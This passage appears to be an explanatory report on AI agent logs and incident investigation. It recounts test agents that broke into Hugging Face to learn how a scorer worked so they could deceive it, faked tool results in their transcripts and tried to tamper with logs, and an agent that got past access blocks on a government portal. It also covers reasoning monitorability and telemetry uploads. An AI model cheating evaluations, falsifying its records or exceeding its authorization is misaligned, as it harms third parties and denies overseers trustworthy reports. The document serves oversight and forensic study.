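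In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI states that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is the degree to which a person or program can detect from a model's reasoning what it is doing and why. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a finding about its own product. The result means that investigators can't assume that reasoning text becomes more informative as models improve, or that a test of one model applies to its successor.

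### What imperfect reasoning text is good for

An incomplete record of a model's reasoning can still reveal a lot. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check whether another, while training on programming tasks, tried to pass the tests without solving the problem. The monitor caught far more of these attempts when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs, because the monitored model often wrote openly about what it was going to do.

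Whether the reasoning text reveals that a model used a hint also depends on how hard the hint is to use. The hints in the Anthropic study were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything about them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that models could use only by working through several steps. When models used these hints, the reasoning text almost always showed it. Problems that need a long plan are therefore more likely to leave traces in the text than a small bias in a single choice.

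This makes reasoning text more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If the text before step 5 is "the June rate gives a lower price, and the customer will like that", the investigator has a strong lead. If it is "use the exchange rate from the file", the agent may have overlooked the newer rate, or it may have chosen the file for another reason. In either case, the investigator can test the explanation with two groups of forks, one with the June file in the model's input and one without it.

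## What logs showed in real incidents and everyday use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. The case is a good test of what logs can establish about an unstaged failure, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each recorded the attack from their own side and an independent team later read OpenAI's records.

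### Three sets of records

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company had the logs of its own servers. While stopping the attack, it also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had taken over and used as a base. Much of what the agents had sent was encrypted, but Hugging Face deciphered most of it.

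OpenAI had a transcript of each agent's run, with the agent's actions and full reasoning in order. It also had the messages the agents left for each other and the alerts from its security monitoring. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. OpenAI gave them copies of records but no direct access to its systems.

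| Party | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own servers; some of the agents' logs from the outside server | The agents' reasoning; the name of the model; the remaining agent logs |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with full reasoning; the agents' messages; security alerts | Hugging Face's server logs |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files | Exact times of most actions; nearly everything from before 7 July |

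Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could identify the other side of the attack from its own records alone. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. It had also found the internet name of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account. The two companies could match their records because both contained these few exact identifiers.

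Hugging Face's timeline describes the attacker as a single agent, while OpenAI's transcripts show hundreds. Agents that share a base and a set of stolen keys look much alike from the outside, so a victim's log can record every action accurately and still be wrong about how many agents were acting.

### What the transcripts left out

Wijk and colleagues received the 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI in two overlapping sets. For their first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, which it had found by searching for the address of the agents' main message board. The larger set allowed the investigators to correct some mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that was directing hundreds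 of others. The selection of logs can therefore affect an investigation's findings even when no entry has been altered.

To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. The rest was missing partly because some transcripts ended early and partly because resets returned agents' containers to an earlier state. A reset wiped the latest entries from an agent's transcript, but any messages the agent had sent since that earlier state stayed on the board.

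These transcripts were therefore not append-only in practice. A log stored outside the container would have kept the entries from before each reset, followed by an entry for the reset itself. The investigators could measure the gap only because the board, a second record, was unaffected by the resets.

The board was also incomplete. OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the messages the agents exchanged through the package store, but some agents also shared files on outside services. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights that would probably have let them delete messages. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded, and they think it unlikely that the board was significantly altered.

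The names on the messages were not reliable either, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another. At least 19 agents then began publishing cryptographic keys and signing their messages, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. The investigators identified the senders of unsigned messages by finding the matching actions in transcripts.

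The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate the action times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. ActiveGraph avoids this work by giving every event a timestamp.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know. An agent cannot record why something else shut it down, so the program that starts and stops agents needs its own log.

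### Tool results that agents faked

Agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the result in the transcript is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had replaced a part of the system that carries out tool calls, so the transcript shows a command that never ran, followed by the output of another command that it does not show.

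Wijk and colleagues found only small tests that were easy to spot. They looked for larger deceptions and found none, but more skilful fakes would be harder to notice. The figure of 96 is probably too low, because the automated search behind it missed at least one known case. An agent had to set up the method before using it, and those steps appear in its transcript, so a reader who finds them knows from which point the tool results may be false.

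OpenAI writes that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their records, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the "SPOOFTEST" result, which was in a transcript that OpenAI itself had supplied. The graders and monitors may use a different record, but the report does not describe one. For now, the SPOOFTEST example is stronger evidence than OpenAI's general statement.

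Dai and colleagues' experiments showed that a hash chain verifies even when the harness records false entries. The July transcripts show that agents can produce such entries without human help. In this case the agents hoped to deceive an automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no mention of deceiving a human in the reasoning they read. The entries would still have misled a person who relied on the transcript.

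### How the investigators read so much text

Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action per minute would need twelve days without a break to read Hugging Face's 17,600 actions. Hugging Face had AI agents read them instead. Within hours, the agents produced a timeline and a list of the stolen keys, and separated real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen keys in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity filters. An organization that expects to investigate its own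 agents should therefore test in advance whether its model will process such logs.

The transcripts took much more work than Hugging Face's list, because many ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues analyzed them with GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to read, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings.

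Some of the agents' analysis was also wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Estimates of tampering also depended on the criteria used. By a strict standard, at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria came to about 50%.

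More subtly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen keys to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first may have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

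GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. If another model is available, investigators should have it check at least a sample of the findings. The weak results on long logs in failure-attribution benchmarks are another reason to check.

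### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the whole attack was an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. Both claims are inferences from the agents' actions, because Hugging Face had no access to their reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues did have access and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal one. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified flaw. Many had tasks where using it was impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so they could deceive it.

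OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags and received full marks. Without their reasoning, an investigator would see agents that already had the answers break into another company, apparently to look for answers. Only the reasoning text shows that they did this because they falsely believed the check existed.

The evidence on motives is weaker than this clear story suggests. It comes mostly from one analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An AI agent read their transcripts and listed every reason they gave:

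| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access keys | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have given both of the top two reasons. When the analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. All three accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the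 test, and that conclusion is well supported. The narrower claim about the scorer is plausible, but people still need to check it.

The agents also seem to have known that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues report strong evidence that such statements were common, but that evidence comes from automated scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time.

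The reasoning text here deserves some trust, even though models often leave out what influenced them. The agents' plans needed many steps, and METR's tests with difficult hints suggest that such plans are more likely to show up in the reasoning. The agents also wrote openly about faking their transcripts, apparently expecting the scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning. A model that expected someone to read its reasoning too might write differently.

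### Records that nobody acted on

OpenAI's systems had recorded signs of trouble long before the attack. An agent left the first request for help in the package store on 12 May. Around 26 May, one of the company's internal teams noticed an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Three security alerts followed:

| Alert | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
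|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An ExploitGym run was using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network | Advised that it was not necessary to stop the run |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of the package store | Took the store offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

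OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. The staff who handled the June alert had already identified the board. The information was in the company's records and some employees knew it, but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

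The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had transcripts of it for a week but did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. The alert of 19 July concerned different activity, directed at OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face detected the attack sooner because it had AI models sorting through its security data as it came in. Better recording would have done little to shorten the delay at OpenAI, because somebody still had to read the records while the agents were running and then tell the right people.

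OpenAI has since reviewed the reasoning in millions of past runs. It found that some forms of cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents had increased during training. It also tested its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls before they run, on some of the transcripts from July. The reviewer had not been switched on during the evaluation. In these preliminary tests, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

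A second case, which came to light in 2026, shows that tracing an agent's actions can depend heavily on the other party's logs. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials found that the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI notified the government.

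Files the agent wrote can still be on the server weeks later, but reading a file usually leaves no trace except in an access log. The statement that no one knows of any personal Medicare information being accessed is therefore only as reliable as the portal's log. OpenAI's log could help check this, since it should contain any text the portal returned to the agent.

To find where any delay in reporting the access arose, an investigator would need to know the date of the access and also when the agent's calls reached OpenAI's log, when somebody there first read them, and when the company contacted the government. If the log includes failed calls, a simple search should have found the agent's repeated attempts to get past the blocks, so a long gap before anyone noticed would suggest that nobody had looked.

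### DeepSeek Harness in everyday use

Most session logs come from ordinary work and never become part of an investigation. Daily users of DeepSeek Harness (dsh) rose from about 271,000 at the end of September 2026 to 1.54 million on 4 November, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*. The figures come from DeepSeek, which counts users who connect to its own servers, so they probably exclude people who use dsh only with other companies' models.

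DeepSeek also counts about 35,000 plugins. The Business Times reports that 60% of users have built at least one, while Global Times reports that 60% have "built or installed" one. The second version is easier to believe, because 60% of 1.54 million users is 924,000 people, and if each had built a plugin, there would be far more than 35,000, unless DeepSeek's count excludes private plugins. Either way, a large share of users run a nonstandard harness, so an investigator can't assume that two dsh logs came from the same code.

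Together, these users consume about 92 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60 million each. The logs are much shorter, because the harness resends the earlier conversation with every request but needs to log it only once. They are still too long for most people to read, so a user will probably open the log only when something has gone wrong.

### The copy that goes to DeepSeek

The user may not have the only copy. Lasn, a developer who examined the dsh source code in November 2026, reports that dsh sends the session log to DeepSeek with every model request unless the user turns this off. A code change on 14 September made the upload the default. It is one of four kinds of data that dsh sends by default:

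| Upload | What it contains | Does the telemetry switch stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Working folder, prompts, tool arguments and results, failed attempts, feedback notes | No |
| Plugin list | Name and version of every active plugin, including private ones | No |
| Desktop analytics | Device and account identifiers, details of the computer | No |
| Feedback | The session so far, whenever the user rates a message | Yes |

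According to the user guide, the telemetry switch turns off usage telemetry "entirely". It controls one plugin, and a different plugin sends the session log. Lasn quotes DeepSeek's command-line reference, which confirms that the telemetry settings do not affect this upload.

This is one developer's reading of one version, and DeepSeek may change the defaults. But Lasn names the code change and the files, so anyone can check the claim in the public repository. The modified copy of dsh in *Beyond the Black Box* leaves out such uploads, which supports part of the claim.

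Users of the web and desktop versions can turn off the session log upload in the general settings. The setting's label mentions the official model API, which suggests that the upload happens only when dsh uses DeepSeek's own model service. Command-line users have to change a configuration file. Someone who turns the upload off to keep a task private has to leave it off afterwards, because dsh sends the events it recorded in the meantime once the upload is turned back on.

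A user of DeepSeek's models already sends the company every prompt and tool result in the model's input. Uploading the session log adds data that isn't in that input, such as messages hidden by compaction, failed attempts and events that plugins write for their own use. If a plugin removes a customer's address from the model's input but keeps the original in its own event, the upload may include the address.

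The uploads could in principle help an investigator. DeepSeek receives a copy of the log during the work, and the user can't alter that copy later. The plugin list contains the names and versions needed to work out which code was running, and the log itself may not include them. But DeepSeek would have to keep this data and be willing to release it. An outside witness could reveal later changes to the log without receiving its content.

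### Full logs and privacy

Suppose the online shop's agent looks up an order to answer a customer's question about a late delivery, and the tool returns the customer's name, address and purchases. If the agent then sends the parcel to the wrong place, the shop needs this result in the log to find out whether the database or the agent was at fault. But the log and every copy of it contain the customer's address even when nothing goes wrong. According to Lasn, DeepSeek's privacy policy allows the company to store personal data in China and use it to train models.

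Halo-record's hashes and redacted summaries avoid the problem, but the shop could not use them to find out which address the agent used. A full log kept on the shop's own systems is more useful, provided that few people can read it and the shop deletes it after a fixed time.

Companies also treat logs as trade secrets. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. They had to paraphrase other passages, and OpenAI removed some figures and details. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they mark in the text, but readers can't check this. Letting an outside investigator see everything but publish only part of it is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI also set the dates and agreed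 to the questions that the investigation covered.

The July case gives some idea of how long logs should be kept. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 69 days after the first request for help appeared in the package store. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would still have had records of the attack, but it would have lost everything from before 20 June, including the May messages that show how the agents began leaving notes.

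### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, and help the provider and the organization using the system monitor how it works. The provider (Article 19) and the organization using the system (Article 26) must each keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

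These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

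Many agents will never fall under these rules. The online shop's agent isn't high-risk when it fixes a pricing error, but it would be if it ranked job applicants. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's evaluation.

Both duties to keep logs cover only logs the organization controls. If the shop used a hosted agent whose session the vendor maintains, the shop would have to keep only the events it had received and stored, and the vendor would be responsible for the rest. Before signing a contract, the shop should find out how long the vendor keeps its logs and whether it will hand them over.

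The three articles don't require append-only storage, a hash chain or an outside witness. They also don't require a general-purpose agent's log to contain the model's full input, the plugin versions or the reasoning text. A log could meet the six-month rule and still leave out most of what the investigators needed in July. Stricter requirements may come from customers and insurers. Brian Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Help Net Security that a standard called AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logs, and that insurers are starting to ask for the same. Kuan, who hopes to earn money from this demand, says it is only beginning to form.
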